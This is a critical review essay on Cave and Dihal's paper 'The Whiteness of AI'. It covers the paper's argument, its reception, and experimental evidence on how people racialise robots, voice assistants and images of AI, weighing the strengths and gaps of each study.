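# Cave and Dihal's "The Whiteness of AI": the argument, the evidence and the replies

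## The paper, its terms and what it claims

*The Whiteness of AI* (2020) is a paper by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal on how people in the English-speaking West picture intelligent machines. When it came out, Cave was executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, and Dihal led the centre's "Decolonising AI" initiative. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* received the manuscript in January 2020 and published it online on 6 August and in volume 33, pages 685 to 703. The Leverhulme Trust funded both authors. Dihal also had grants from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and from DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit at the AI company DeepMind.

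Cave and Dihal claim that real and fictional AI is mostly white in colour, White in ethnicity, or both, and that the more human a machine looks, the more its features resemble those of White people. Western societies have for centuries credited White people with intelligence, power and fitness for professional work, and Cave and Dihal think that writers, engineers and illustrators draw on that association when they imagine a machine with the same qualities. The resulting pictures then help to sustain the association, and the paper's warnings about harm start from this effect.

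### White, white and the racial frame

Cave and Dihal write "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour, in line with the growing practice of capitalising "Black". The distinction is important because a robot with a white plastic shell is white, but whether it is also White depends on how people see it.

Cave and Dihal call such a machine racialised, meaning that someone has given it characteristics by which a society tells races apart. They take the details from the sociologist Joe Feagin, who describes how people use physical traits to separate groups, link those traits to cultural ones, and use both to rank the groups as superior or inferior. Cave and Dihal read "physical" broadly enough to include voice and accent, and "cultural" to include dialect, manners, dress, diligence, trustworthiness, inventiveness and intellectual ability. On this reading, a program without a body can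 have a race, since it has a voice, or at least a way of putting sentences together.

This broad definition could make the argument circular. If intellectual ability is itself a racial marker, a machine might count as White simply for being intelligent, which is close to what the paper sets out to show. In practice, the survey of machines relies on colour, faces, casting and dialect, so the problem is mostly confined to the definition.

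The paper's central concept also comes from Feagin, who in 2006 coined the term "white racial frame" for the stereotypes, images, stories, emotions and inclinations to discriminate that together rank White people above others in Western societies. Cave and Dihal hold that the frame was strongest in the age of colonial expansion and that it persists. A culture shares the frame, so a designer can work within it without meaning to. Cave and Dihal read pictures of AI as products of this frame.

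Cave and Dihal say their primary intention is to "make strange" Whiteness, which means describing it so that readers notice it and stop taking it for granted. They take this aim from the film scholar Richard Dyer, who argued in *White* (1997) that White people in the West tend to see others as having a race and themselves as just people, so Whiteness becomes the norm and White people stop noticing it. The Black feminist writer bell hooks, whom Cave and Dihal also cite, pointed out that it was never invisible to anyone else. Cave and Dihal add that technology companies particularly need this exercise, because many people in Silicon Valley consider it a virtue not to see race.

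Cave and Dihal work in critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how laws, institutions and culture maintain racial inequality, and they describe their methods as qualitative. They quote the historian Carolyn de la Peña's warning that studying Whiteness means working with "evidence more interpretive than tangible". They report other researchers' experiments, but they do not count films or robots themselves or give a rule for choosing their examples. Their examples can therefore show that White machines are common and famous, but not what share of all machines they make up or how that share has changed.

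The claim covers only the Anglophone West, although some of the examples come from elsewhere. *Metropolis* is a German film, and the robot Pepper is a product of the Japanese group SoftBank. Cave and Dihal could reply that Western audiences have absorbed both, but they do not discuss the point.

### The four kinds of machine

The survey starts with real humanoid robots. Cave and Dihal cite the roboticist Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who had observed that most of the main research platforms for social robotics have white casings and are "presumably White". Their examples were Nao, a small humanoid common in university laboratories; Pepper, a larger robot that talks to customers in shops; and PR2, a two-armed machine on wheels. Cave and Dihal also cite the media scholar Jennifer Rhee, who had made a similar remark about Kismet, an early MIT research robot with blue eyes, light brown eyebrows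 and pink ears, and about two talking dolls with blonde hair.

Cave and Dihal also cite Laurel Riek and Don Howard, who complained in a proposed code of ethics for robotics in 2014 that nearly all realistic humanoid robots had Asian or Caucasian features. This shows a narrow range and supports the charge that Black robots are rare (Riek and Howard name Bina48, from Hanson Robotics, as an exception). But it supports Cave and Dihal's argument less than they suggest, because it does not show that Whiteness alone is the norm. Riek and Howard do, however, call the appearance, behaviour and voice of most such robots Eurocentric.

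The most famous example is Sophia, also from Hanson Robotics, a lifelike head that sometimes has an upper body. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship and the United Nations Development Programme named it an "Innovation Champion". There is little doubt that viewers are meant to read its face as white. The philosopher Shelley Park (2021) notes in *More than Skin Deep* that its creator, David Hanson, has said he modelled it partly on Audrey Hepburn and partly on his wife.

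Chatbots and voice assistants have no face, so Cave and Dihal examine language. Their earliest case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966 to imitate conversation by text. Mark Marino, a scholar of digital writing, argued that ELIZA performed "standard white middle-class English", a dialect taken to have no cultural origin. Their present-day example is an anecdote from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* (2019). A former Apple employee, who described himself as neither Black nor Hispanic, had worked on speech recognition for Siri. While his team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, he asked his boss about African American English. The boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market".

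The paper reports this story second-hand, and it concerns the speech Siri could recognize rather than the voice in which Siri answers. Another of Benjamin's cases fits the claim better, that of a Black computer scientist who gave his own app a White voice because he thought a Black one would "create friction" with users. Cave and Dihal conclude that some designers make their products White without noticing and that others do so deliberately.

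Cave and Dihal first appeal to common experience in discussing stock images, the pictures that agencies sell to illustrate articles and presentations. They write that anyone in the field will know that humanlike AI in such images is overwhelmingly white and arguably White. The same pictures appear in newspapers, on corporate slides and even on the covers of critical academic books, including Harry Collins's *Artifictional Intelligence* and Anthony Elliott's *The Culture of AI*, both from 2018. Cave and Dihal also cite two Google image searches from April 2020 as support.

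The paper's longest list of examples comes from film and television. White actors play the Terminator (Arnold Schwarzenegger), the artificial humans, or "replicants", of *Blade Runner* (Rutger Hauer and Sean Young among them), the android Ava in *Ex Machina* (Alicia Vikander) and the robot double of Maria in *Metropolis* (Brigitte Helm). The list also includes RoboCop, though he is a human policeman rebuilt as a machine. White actors also voice bodiless AIs, such as the ship's computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the operating system Samantha in *Her*. Cave and Dihal note that Hispanic people make up 18% of the US population, yet they find only one Hispanic robot in US screen fiction. That robot, Bender Rodríguez of the cartoon *Futurama*, was built in Mexico and has a White voice actor.

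Cave and Dihal cite the series *Westworld* and *Humans* as exceptions, since both have large casts of androids with a mix of skin tones and ethnicities. They treat the shows as very recent attempts to address the problem, though both were several years old by 2020.

### Explanations and harms

Cave and Dihal offer three explanations of the pattern. The first is that mostly White industries produce White machines by default, because their members do not notice Whiteness as a feature. The second is that the White racial frame credits White people with intelligence, professionalism and power, so people imagine a machine with those attributes as White. The third is that White machines let people imagine a "White utopia", a life of ease in which machines do the work and people of colour are absent.

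Cave and Dihal also warn of three harms. Pictures of White machines could reinforce the prejudices behind them and influence who enters the field and who gets hired. The pictures could place machines above people of colour in a social hierarchy, at a time when automated systems make more and more decisions about people. They could also skew public debate towards the risks and benefits of AI for White middle-class men. Cave and Dihal present all of this tentatively and close by asking for more research on both the explanations and the harms.

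### Reception

The University of Cambridge's press release, *Whiteness of AI erases people of colour from our 'imagined futures'* (2020), issued on the day of publication, dropped much of that caution. It opened by describing how portrayals of AI affect humanity's view of the future, whereas the paper makes its claim about one part of the world. Cave and Dihal had written in the paper that biased images "could contribute" to keeping the workforce racially uniform, but in the release Dihal said outright that people of colour will find it harder to get ahead in AI because the technology seems White.

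Journalists mostly reported the stronger version of the claim. The Next Web's *Depictions of AI are overwhelmingly white and that's a serious problem* (2020) said the researchers feared the images were already creating a homogenous workforce that builds bias into its algorithms. VentureBeat's *Researchers say the whiteness of AI in pop culture* (2020) discussed the paper alongside other work from the same summer, including Devin Guillory's proposals for combating anti-Blackness among AI researchers and a paper on anticolonial AI by DeepMind researchers, published in the same journal as Cave and Dihal's. The Independent, the Telegraph, Sky, ITV and the BBC covered the story within days, according to *The Whiteness of AI*, a news item from Cave's college, Hughes Hall. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence archived a broadcast about it from 11 August in *Whiteness in AI* (2020).

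Scholars took longer to respond, and those who wrote in *Philosophy & Technology* shared the paper's starting point. Park accepted the broad finding in 2021 but asked for more attention to gender and to the many kinds of Whiteness on screen. Cave and Dihal replied that October in a five-page paper, *Race and AI*. In 2022 the journal published another commentary, which was sympathetic to the thesis but criticized the choice of films.

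Outright rejection of the paper came from outside the academic journals. In April 2021, the online magazine Quillette published *The White of the AI*, an essay that dismissed the paper's evidence as a handful of selected images and its theory as an intrusion of the humanities into engineering.

The paper has had some practical effect, partly through Dihal's work. She and Tania Duarte wrote *Better Images of AI* (2023), a guide to choosing and making pictures of AI, which the Leverhulme Centre published jointly with the organisation We and AI. According to the project it came from, also called Better Images of AI, the guide draws on a year of roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education, research, policy and the arts. Its intended readers include the journalists and communications officers who choose stock images.

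Researchers who build or test speaking machines have used the paper mainly as a starting point. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), which covers the design of a synthetic voice that listeners would hear as African American, gives the debate about the Whiteness of AI as its main context. It lists the harms as consequences that Cave and Dihal "point out", although they wrote only that these harms "could" or "might" occur.

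Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, cite the paper in a single sentence, for the view that people imagine and depict AI as White by default. They study what happens when someone asks for a different race. They begin with Liv, an AI profile that Meta introduced in 2023 as a "proud Black queer momma of two" and later shut down after critics called it a caricature. They then had three language models play companions of various races and fill in standard questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness. In all three models, the Asian male characters scored as more submissive than the White ones. In two of them, both with openly available weights, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male characters also scored as more aggressive.

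## The evidence that people see machines as having a race

Cave and Dihal's argument depends on three factual claims: that most intelligent machines are white in colour, that people read white machines as White, and that people treat a machine differently according to the race they see in it. These claims need separate evidence, since people could see a robot as White without treating it any better. The evidence on colour is fairly strong, but the evidence on perception and treatment is patchier, and several newer results conflict with older ones.

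### The colour of machines

On 13 April 2020 Cave and Dihal ran their two Google image searches through the anonymous Tor browser, so that their search histories and locations would not affect the results. The first search, for "artificial intelligence", returned 17 pictures. Many showed brains and circuits, which they considered too abstract to have a race. From four pictures, two of White human hands and two of humanoid robots coloured white, they inferred that "inasmuch as the machines are racialised, they are racialised as White". But only two of the four pictures show machines, and the inference assumes that a robot coloured white is racially White.

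Cave and Dihal's search for "artificial intelligence robot" produced 18 pictures, mostly of white robots. This is better evidence about robots than about AI, because the search included the word "robot".

The essay in Quillette concentrated on this part of the paper. Its writer, who had co-written a book on AI and robotics, counted 39 images in the paper: 35 search results, two book covers, a photograph of Sophia and a still of Alicia Vikander in *Ex Machina*. The 18 pictures from the second search showed fewer than ten different robots, most of them computer graphics. The writer found the blue backgrounds in the first search more striking than any Whiteness, and pointed out that white stands out well against blue. The writer also argued that robots are white because plastic is naturally white, and that a white plastic robot suggests race hardly more than a white bathtub does.

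The objection about sample size is sound for the images, but it doesn't cover the robots and films that Cave and Dihal describe only in words. The explanation from plastic is weaker. If most of the pictured robots are computer graphics, as the writer says, an artist chose their colour and could have chosen another. The writer also accuses Cave and Dihal of leaving out counterexamples. This is fair for Kyoko, the Japanese robot in *Ex Machina*, and for the androids that the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built in his own likeness, but wrong for *Westworld*, which Cave and Dihal name as an exception. The writer also denies that AI is a White field at all, citing the many authors named Singh at a conference on fairness in AI and the size of the Indian and Chinese workforces. The size of those workforces is weak evidence about pictures of AI in the English-speaking West.

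The philosopher Robert Sparrow had made a larger and more systematic count before Cave and Dihal published. His paper *Do robots have race?* (2019) used the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, which scores robots by how human they look. He took the 125 robots that scored 25 or more, which excluded only the most obviously non-humanoid ones. Ninety of them (72%) were entirely or mostly white. Of these, 61 were white all over apart from grey or black joints, 21 were white with a splash of another colour, and eight were mostly white with a larger coloured area. Of the other 35, 16 were silver, 14 were a bright colour such as blue or red, three were mostly black or brown, and two were grey. Many of the 125 were student projects that will never go on sale, so Sparrow also looked at four robots that companies sell or researchers commonly use (Pepper, Nao, Buddy and Jibo) and found that all four were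 mostly white.

The most careful audit of images is *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, 2021). On 27 February 2020, about six weeks before Cave and Dihal's searches, the researchers had 200 automated browsers look up "artificial intelligence" on six search engines at the same moment. Search engines shuffle their results, so pooling many simultaneous searches is less likely to mislead than relying on one. Two people then coded the top 30 results from each engine by hand.

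The first ten results on most of the Western engines were largely abstract, with schematic brains and bluish figures that the coders assigned to no race. Cave and Dihal's first search gave similar results. When the coders saw a race, it was almost always White. Only the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex returned any non-White figures, and nearly all of those were human developers or users. Two images in the whole audit showed the AI itself with black or brown skin. The audit supports the charge that AI is rarely pictured as Black or Brown, but it suggests that an ordinary search for AI in early 2020 mostly produced pictures without a clear race.

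*Low-cost social robot designs for education*, a review of cheap classroom robots, also found that white was the most common colour, followed by brown or wood and by blue. The wooden robots show that material does influence colour, at least when builders have little money. The image searches predate the spread of AI image generators, so they may not describe the pictures of 2026.

### From white to White

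Makhortykh and colleagues followed Cave and Dihal in telling their coders to count an android made of white material as White, so their study cannot show whether people see white machines as White. Sparrow was more careful, writing that most humanoid robots are white "and therefore, perhaps, White".

Most writers cite an experiment by Bartneck, Yogeeswaran, Sparrow and colleagues, reported in *Robots and racism* (2018). The researchers recoloured pictures of the robot Nao to match the skin of Black and White people in photographs, then asked participants to name its race, with "does not apply" as one of the options. According to Cave and Dihal, between 53% and 70% of participants, depending on the experiment, named the race that matched the robot's colour, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply".

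*Robots Can Be More Than Black And White* (Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2019), a follow-up, reported similar figures for the lighter robot. In its first experiment, 65% of participants called the lighter robot White and 47% called the darker one Black. In the second, which added a brown robot, 66% still called the lightest robot White, but only 28% called the darkest one Black, and 22% called it Latino or Hispanic. The race people saw in the darker robots evidently depended on which other robots were there for comparison.

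These results show that people will assign a race to a robot with a human skin tone. The "White" robot was the colour of a White woman's skin, so the results do not show that people assign a race to white plastic. Addison and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment with true black and white robots and with blue, green and red ones. Giving people a list of races may also prompt them to think of race when they otherwise would not. Sparrow suggested asking people to describe robots in their own words and seeing whether race came up.

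*Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) came close to doing this. The researchers asked 1,038 Americans to choose a robot for each of several jobs from drawings in different colours, and to explain each choice. Of the 4,146 explanations, 52% were practical and only 1.2% referred to a racial or other social identity. But some participants said that a robot should look neutral or should not have a human skin colour, and the share of such answers rose from 2.5% for the least humanlike robots to 10.6% for the most humanlike. This suggests that people are more likely to associate a robot's colour with race when the robot looks more human, which fits Cave and Dihal's view. It gives less support to the idea that people see race in the plainer white machines that make up much of Sparrow's count.

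Sparrow also argues from particular robots. In the 1930s the Westinghouse company toured the United States with "Rastus the mechanical man", a robot with black rubber skin and cotton overalls that copied a racist stereotype of a Black sharecropper. Sparrow reasons that if a black surface could make Rastus Black, white surfaces may make Pepper and Nao White, though he grants that this is not proof. But Rastus also had facial features and clothes that suggested a race, and Pepper has nothing comparable. Sparrow's own count includes five robots with white skin whose hair or faces mark them as Asian, so a white surface is not enough to make a robot White. He thinks silver and gold robots may be White too, but the claim would then cover most robots of any colour and be harder to test.

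Experts disagree sharply about how to interpret Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus, which has a mostly white body and a black head. According to Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*, the digital ethics expert Davi Ottenheimer thought that Tesla's 2021 presentation of the robot evoked blackface and the fantasy of a controllable Black servant, whereas Sparrow reads the design as White. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia of the University of Lyon 2 suspects that the interest in race is distorting how people see the colours.

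The evidence is better for voices, because researchers can test the product that people use. For *Siri, you've changed!*, Holliday (2023) played four American Siri voices to 485 listeners in the United States in April 2021, while Apple was still testing two of them. All four voices read the same passage, so listeners could not judge race from word choice or grammar. Of the two voices that Apple already offered, 73% of listeners heard the male one as White and 78% heard the female one as White, and at most 3% heard either as Black. About 37% heard one of the new voices as Black and 42% heard the other as Black, but slightly more listeners heard each as White. The listeners' own race made no significant difference.

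This supports what Cave and Dihal say about voice assistants, at least for the period up to 2021, and it is the clearest case of people hearing an unaltered commercial product as White. One weakness is that listeners had to pick from five racial categories with no "does not apply" option, a problem the Nao experiments avoided. Apple's new voices also make the finding partly historical.

### Whether people treat machines differently by race

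Cave and Dihal rely on three experiments to show that racial prejudice carries over to machines. In one, Bartneck and colleagues adapted a timed game that psychologists introduced in 2002. Players see a figure holding either a gun or a harmless object and must decide whether to shoot. With human figures, players tend to shoot armed Black men faster than armed White men, and to spare unarmed White men faster than unarmed Black men, a pattern called shooter bias. Bartneck and colleagues mixed pictures of people with pictures of recoloured Nao robots and found shooter bias towards both.

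In *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018) criticised the study as a "classic case of social priming", meaning that the set-up had prompted participants to think about race. Participants had rated Black and White Americans before playing a game that showed them both humans and robots.

Addison and colleagues addressed this in their first experiment by removing the humans and asking about race only after the game. The bias partly remained among the 106 participants. They took longer to spare an unarmed dark robot than an unarmed light one, but there was no difference in reaction times for armed robots or in accuracy. The delay averaged only five to eight thousandths of a second.

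In their second experiment, with 312 participants, they added the brown robot and two models besides Nao. They found no significant shooter bias overall, and no sign of it for Nao alone. They suggest that a more varied set of robots may reduce racial bias, but other explanations are possible. Fewer people saw the darkest robot as Black this time, so any prejudice against Black people would have had less effect. Some bias also remained. According to a footnote, players were still slower to spare the dark version of one model, the toy robot Robosapien. In earlier research with human figures, adding Latino and Asian men had not removed the bias against Black men, so the results for robots did not simply reproduce those for humans.

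Cave and Dihal do not mention that the newer of the two shooter studies, by Addison and colleagues, found the effect in its first experiment but not in its second. They also quote a sentence from that paper as a finding of both studies, but it comes from the introduction, where it summarises the 2018 results.

Cave and Dihal's third source is Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018), who analysed YouTube comments on videos of three female androids in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*. They counted a comment as dehumanising if it was sexually objectifying, racist or abusive. Of the comments on Bina48, which looks Black, 42% were dehumanising, compared with 36% for Yangyang, which looks Asian, and 18% for Nadine, which looks White. Cave and Dihal write that both the Black and the Asian robot received over twice as many dehumanising comments as the White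 one. The reported ratios are 2.30 for Bina48 and 1.93 for Yangyang, so the claim is true only of Bina48. Comments on Yangyang were also no more negative in overall tone than comments on Nadine.

A more serious limit is that the study had only one robot and one video for each race. Bina48 is a talking head without a body, and any difference in realism, expression or video could have influenced the comments. Strait and colleagues had little choice, since they knew of only one android that looked Black. They also compared the robots with three famous women, and did not find the same pattern among the women. Dehumanising comments made up 11% of the total for Beyoncé, 13% for Cameron Diaz and 17% for the Chinese model Liu Wen. They caution that fame may have protected all three.

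Later studies have had mixed results. Holliday's listeners rated the male one of the two new Siri voices as less competent, less professional and funnier than the others, which matches a known bias against Black human voices. But a 2023 George Washington University press release, *Black AI Bots Perceived As More Competent and Human*, reports the opposite for chatbots. Participants bargained over the price of a New York hotel with a Black, White or Asian avatar, and they rated the Black one as the most competent and the most human. In *A Kind Apart* (2022), Banks and Koban varied a humanoid robot's skin tone and sex traits and found that these had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it. Participants mostly applied stereotypes about robots, according to Scientific American.

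In the largest of these studies, *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2025) showed 421 people four workplaces with no workers in them and asked them to pick one of six robots to work in each. Four of the robots had skin tones taken from photographs of faces, and the other two were silver and teal.

| Workplace | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver or teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
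| Construction site | 8.8% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| Sports field | 8.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 48.7% |
| Home tutoring | 23.5% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 55.1% |
| Hospital | 27.9% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 45.1% |

Participants chose silver or teal robots about half the time. When they did choose a skin tone, they favoured light robots for hospitals and tutoring and dark ones for construction and sport, broadly in line with stereotypes about human workers. But colours also have non-racial associations with these places. In the explanations that He and colleagues analysed, participants said that white looks clean in a hospital and that brown hides the dirt on a building site. He and colleagues suspect that such reasons often hide a racial preference, though they acknowledge that they inferred this from the pattern of choices and did not measure it. A few participants gave openly racial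 reasons, including one who chose a dark robot for the sports field "because most athletes... are black".

One result counts against a purely racial explanation. The robots ranged from a fixed object without limbs to a full human shape, and He and colleagues expected the robot's job to affect colour preferences more when the robot looked more human. Their statistical models did not support this. If people prefer light colours in a hospital even for a machine with no arms or face, some of that preference probably comes from the setting rather than from race.

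A second experiment, with 617 new participants, added a human worker to each scene. Some workers fitted a racial stereotype for the job, such as a Latino builder, and others did not, such as a White builder. Participants chose a robot in the worker's skin tone 19.2% of the time when the worker fitted the stereotype and 6.9% of the time when the worker did not. He and colleagues report that the odds of this choice were nearly six times higher with stereotypical workers, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. In the first experiment, which showed no workers, participants already chose the "stereotyped" colours about 17% of the time and the others about 8% of the time, based on averages of the figures in the table above. Seeing the worker may therefore have added only a little to preferences that the job had already produced.

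### Whether the findings travel

Nearly all of these experiments used American participants, and most showed them drawings, photographs or recordings. Obadia, who studies how people in Europe and Asia deal with robots, told Scientific American that race has not been a significant factor in his fieldwork. He doubts that results from online pictures will hold for physical robots, or that American results will hold elsewhere. Bartneck, whose experiments started much of this research, also warned the magazine against sensationalism, saying that "nobody cares about the color of your washing machine."

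The objection about geography only partly weakens Cave and Dihal's argument, because they make their claim only about the English-speaking West. Still, British and Australian racial categories differ from American ones, and the experiments described here cannot show whether people in those countries see the same races in the same machines. Some evidence suggests that people outside the United States also sort robots into human groups. According to *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent*, researchers in an earlier experiment told German participants that a robot came from either Germany or Turkey, and the participants preferred the German one. But that preference concerned national origin, which the participants learned from a description, not from the robot's colour.

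## Why intelligent machines might be pictured as White

Experiments on how people see machines cannot explain why so many makers give machines White features. Cave and Dihal's first two explanations, one about the makers of machines and the other about the qualities of AI, each combine several claims that are easier to test separately.

### Makers who copy themselves

The first explanation has three steps:

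1. Mostly White industries produce the robots, films and pictures of AI that people in the English-speaking West see.
2. White people in the West tend to regard Whiteness as simply being human, and do not see it as a race.
3. When these makers give a machine human features, they therefore tend to make it White without thinking about it.

Cave and Dihal give no workforce figures for the first step, though few would dispute it for Hollywood. For the second step, they rely on Dyer and on the sociologist Ruth Frankenberg, who called Whiteness an "unmarked marker". Both wrote about White culture in general rather than about people who design robots.

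As for the third step, some makers do build robots that resemble themselves. In *Robotics has a race problem*, Sparrow (2019) mentions the androids that Ishiguro modelled on himself and his wife, and Ibn Sina, a robot from United Arab Emirates University with olive skin, a long grey beard and a turban. But these makers chose the likeness deliberately, so the examples do not show that designers copy themselves without realising it.

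Sparrow suspects that engineers choose white casings for a simpler reason, to make their robots look futuristic, since science fiction has long pictured the future in smooth white and silver. He does not think this excuses the designers, because people may see a race in a robot whatever its designer intended, and because the spotless future of classic science fiction mostly left out people of colour. Even if both points are right, an engineer who picks white plastic because it looks modern is not copying their own skin. But the futuristic style cannot explain why intelligent machines are given White faces or played by White actors.

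Gender further complicates the third step. Park finds it plausible that White designers make White machines, but points out that many designers copy idealised daughters, wives and secretaries rather than themselves. Sophia wears lipstick and eyeshadow, and most voice assistants have female names and voices. Nao and Pepper go by "he", but they are childlike, helpful and obedient, traits that Park links to an ideal of White femininity. Stock pictures are more masculine. Of the 18 robots in Cave and Dihal's second image search, Park counts 14 with features such as square jaws and broad shoulders, several of them posed like Rodin's *Thinker*. Illustrators imagine AI as a solitary male mind, while companies sell sociable female helpers. Designers evidently choose a gender to suit the job, so it is too simple to say that they copy themselves, although they could still leave race at its default.

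Cave and Dihal also consider the first explanation insufficient, because the same mostly White industries have often portrayed aliens as non-White. Ming the Merciless, who first appeared in *Flash Gordon* in 1934, is an alien emperor with the features of an East Asian tyrant. Critics of the *Star Wars* films of 1999 to 2005 saw a West Indian caricature in the clumsy Jar Jar Binks and an antisemitic one in the slave trader Watto. Cave and Dihal reason that if White authors can imagine aliens as non-White, making AI White is also a choice and needs further explanation.

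The comparison with aliens is weaker than it looks and does not prove that there is a further cause, though there may well be one. Under the first explanation, we would expect an author who thinks of White people as "just people" to make outsiders such as Ming and Watto look different. An AI in a film is usually less of an outsider, because somebody in the story built it, and a White inventor leads naturally to a White android. Cave and Dihal also pick aliens that suit their case. Superman comes from another planet and looks like a White American. Finally, the comparison has little bearing on engineers, who do not design aliens.

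### Intelligence and professional work

The second explanation is meant to supply that cause:

1. People think of AI as intelligent and as capable of professional work.
2. The White racial frame credits these qualities mainly to White people.
3. People who share the frame therefore picture a humanlike machine with these qualities as White.

Cave and Dihal include power among the qualities, chiefly because of stories in which machines overtake humans. The first premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on the second, which they support with history. From the seventeenth century on, Europeans increasingly associated intelligence with some peoples more than others, and colonial powers used the idea to justify their rule. Rudyard Kipling called colonised people "Half-devil and half-child" in his poem "The White Man's Burden" (1899). Nineteenth-century scientists tried to measure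 the supposed differences, which Cave and Dihal say led to the IQ test. Open claims of this kind became rarer after the Second World War, but Cave and Dihal cite research showing that unconscious associations persist. Universities had also long excluded people of colour, which kept them out of the professions.

Generality is especially important to the argument because many AI researchers aim for "artificial general intelligence", a system with the flexible abilities of a human. Cave and Dihal draw on the theorists Sylvia Wynter and Alexander Weheliye, who argue that European thought made the White man its model of the human being, treating his reasoning as universal and other people's as limited by their bodies and cultures.

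This history is good evidence that European culture once made these associations, but it is less clear that Americans today reserve intelligence for White people. The stereotypical tutor in experiments by He and colleagues was Asian because stereotype research links Asian people with academic competence. If intelligence alone determined a machine's race, American films should contain more East Asian AIs than they do. Cave and Dihal could answer that the stereotype credits Asian people with skill but not with general intelligence. Their argument would then rest mostly on the claim that general intelligence is associated with White people, for which their evidence is philosophical.

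In the same experiments, when the pictures showed no workers, the link between Whiteness and hospital work was weakest among White participants, the group that the White racial frame favours. They chose the light robot for the hospital only 17.1% of the time, compared with 21.0% for Black, 35.8% for Latino and 37.9% for Asian participants. People of any race can absorb the frame, and White participants may have been more anxious not to seem prejudiced, but the result still fits the argument badly.

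A synthetic voice provides a more direct test of the link with professional standing. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* describes a voice that IBM researchers designed to sound like an educated, professional African American woman. Listeners recruited online made 713 judgements of the speaker's race, 62% of them White and 27% Black. For a comparison voice based on a White woman, the figures were 85% and 2%. When other listeners matched the voices to faces, they gave the African American voice a White face 58% of the time and a Black face 36%. But ten African American employees of an IT company all considered the voice distinctively African American. They suspected that the online listeners expected slang and bad grammar from a Black speaker, and one said the voice was "too proper" for them.

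If they are right, listeners heard professional speech as White, as the second explanation predicts. But the way the voice was trained may also have affected the result. The developers had 5.5 hours of recordings from the African American actor, and to improve the voice's quality they added 60 hours from four speakers who were not African American. This may have weakened the features listeners rely on, and one of the ten employees thought the developers "took a little bit of her Black away". The ten also knew what the developers intended, and they came from the same pool of volunteers who had helped to choose the actor. Most people can hear the difference when it is there. In an earlier experiment with human speakers, listeners identified a speaker's race or ethnicity from the single word "hello" about 70% of the time.

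### White machines that are not intelligent

Park also objects that many White machines on screen have none of these qualities. The robot boy David in *A.I.* is innocent and vulnerable, and Odi, an ageing android in *Humans*, malfunctions and risks being scrapped. Cave and Dihal reply that White characters can be anything, including thieves and thugs, because Western culture treats White people as individuals, while people of colour get a narrow set of stereotyped parts. On this view, clever and powerful machines are almost always White, even though many White machines are neither clever nor powerful.

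Logically, this answers Park, since the claim that intelligent machines are White is compatible with any number of foolish White ones. But it also means that no White machine can count against the thesis. Only a clever, powerful or morally complex machine of another race can, and Cave and Dihal name two, which they present as ways of breaking the pattern. In *Westworld*, Thandiwe Newton plays Maeve, who leads the androids' rebellion, and in *Outside the Wire* (2021) Anthony Mackie plays an android soldier. Two exceptions do not refute a claim about what "almost never" happens, but Cave and Dihal do not say how many would.

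Critics can also explain exceptions away. Darth Vader in *Star Wars* is a powerful cyborg voiced by the Black actor James Earl Jones, but Park thinks he upholds the White frame because the casting links Blackness with the dark side. Park also reads the robot Maria in *Metropolis* as an Orientalist and antisemitic figure, although the White actress who plays her also plays the human Maria. A critic who decides a machine's race and the meaning of its role only after watching the film can make almost any case fit. The thesis could be refuted, but a fair test would need a full list of screen AIs and raters who judged each one's race, intelligence and power without knowing the theory.

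*Ex Machina* (2014) shows how much the evidence depends on what one counts. In the film, the inventor Nathan invites a programmer, Caleb, to meet the android Ava and judge whether she seems human even though she is visibly a machine. In their reply to Park, Cave and Dihal describe three androids in a racial hierarchy. Ava, played by a White actress, is eloquent and creative and manipulates Caleb into letting her escape. Kyoko, played by Sonoya Mizuno, is a silent servant whom Nathan abuses. Cave and Dihal think Caleb mistakes her for a human because a submissive Asian woman seems normal to him. Jasmine, a Black android, appears only briefly and has no head.

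The 2022 commentary that criticised Cave and Dihal's choice of films counted seven robots in *Ex Machina*: three White, three clearly non-White, and Ava, whose race becomes less clear when she covers her frame with skin and an arm from an earlier, Asian-looking android. The earlier android speaks, demands her freedom and smashes her own hands against the glass of her cell. A Hispanic actor, Oscar Isaac, plays Nathan, and the White programmer ends the film locked in the building. The commentary concluded that the film is a poor example of White dominance. But it addressed only the 2020 paper, which mentioned no robot from the film except Ava. By the time the commentary appeared, Cave and Dihal had already published their reading of Kyoko and Jasmine.

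Both sides are partly right. The count disproves any suggestion that the film's robots are nearly all White, and the Asian-looking rebel, whom Cave and Dihal leave out, is more than a submissive stereotype. But her rebellion fails and she ends up as spare parts, while Ava is the only robot who leaves. This supports Cave and Dihal's point about roles, though Nathan also discarded the three White prototypes.

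### Robots as servants

Not all the attributes of AI suggest Whiteness, because most robots are also servants. The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for a worker or slave, and Sparrow argues that people soon associated robots with the history of slavery, particularly in the United States. He cites the scholar Louis Chude-Sokei, who found that arguments over whether robots could be sentient closely follow older arguments over whether Africans had souls. Sparrow writes that modern robots have "White bodies but servile (read 'Black') souls".

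The robot Rastus shows that a company could once make a robot's servile role visible in its appearance. Its performances included having an apple shot off its head, and a newspaper caption called it a "Realistic Mechanical Negro". According to Sparrow, the scholar Simone Browne has argued that Rastus reassured White factory workers that they would keep their racial privilege even if robots threatened their jobs.

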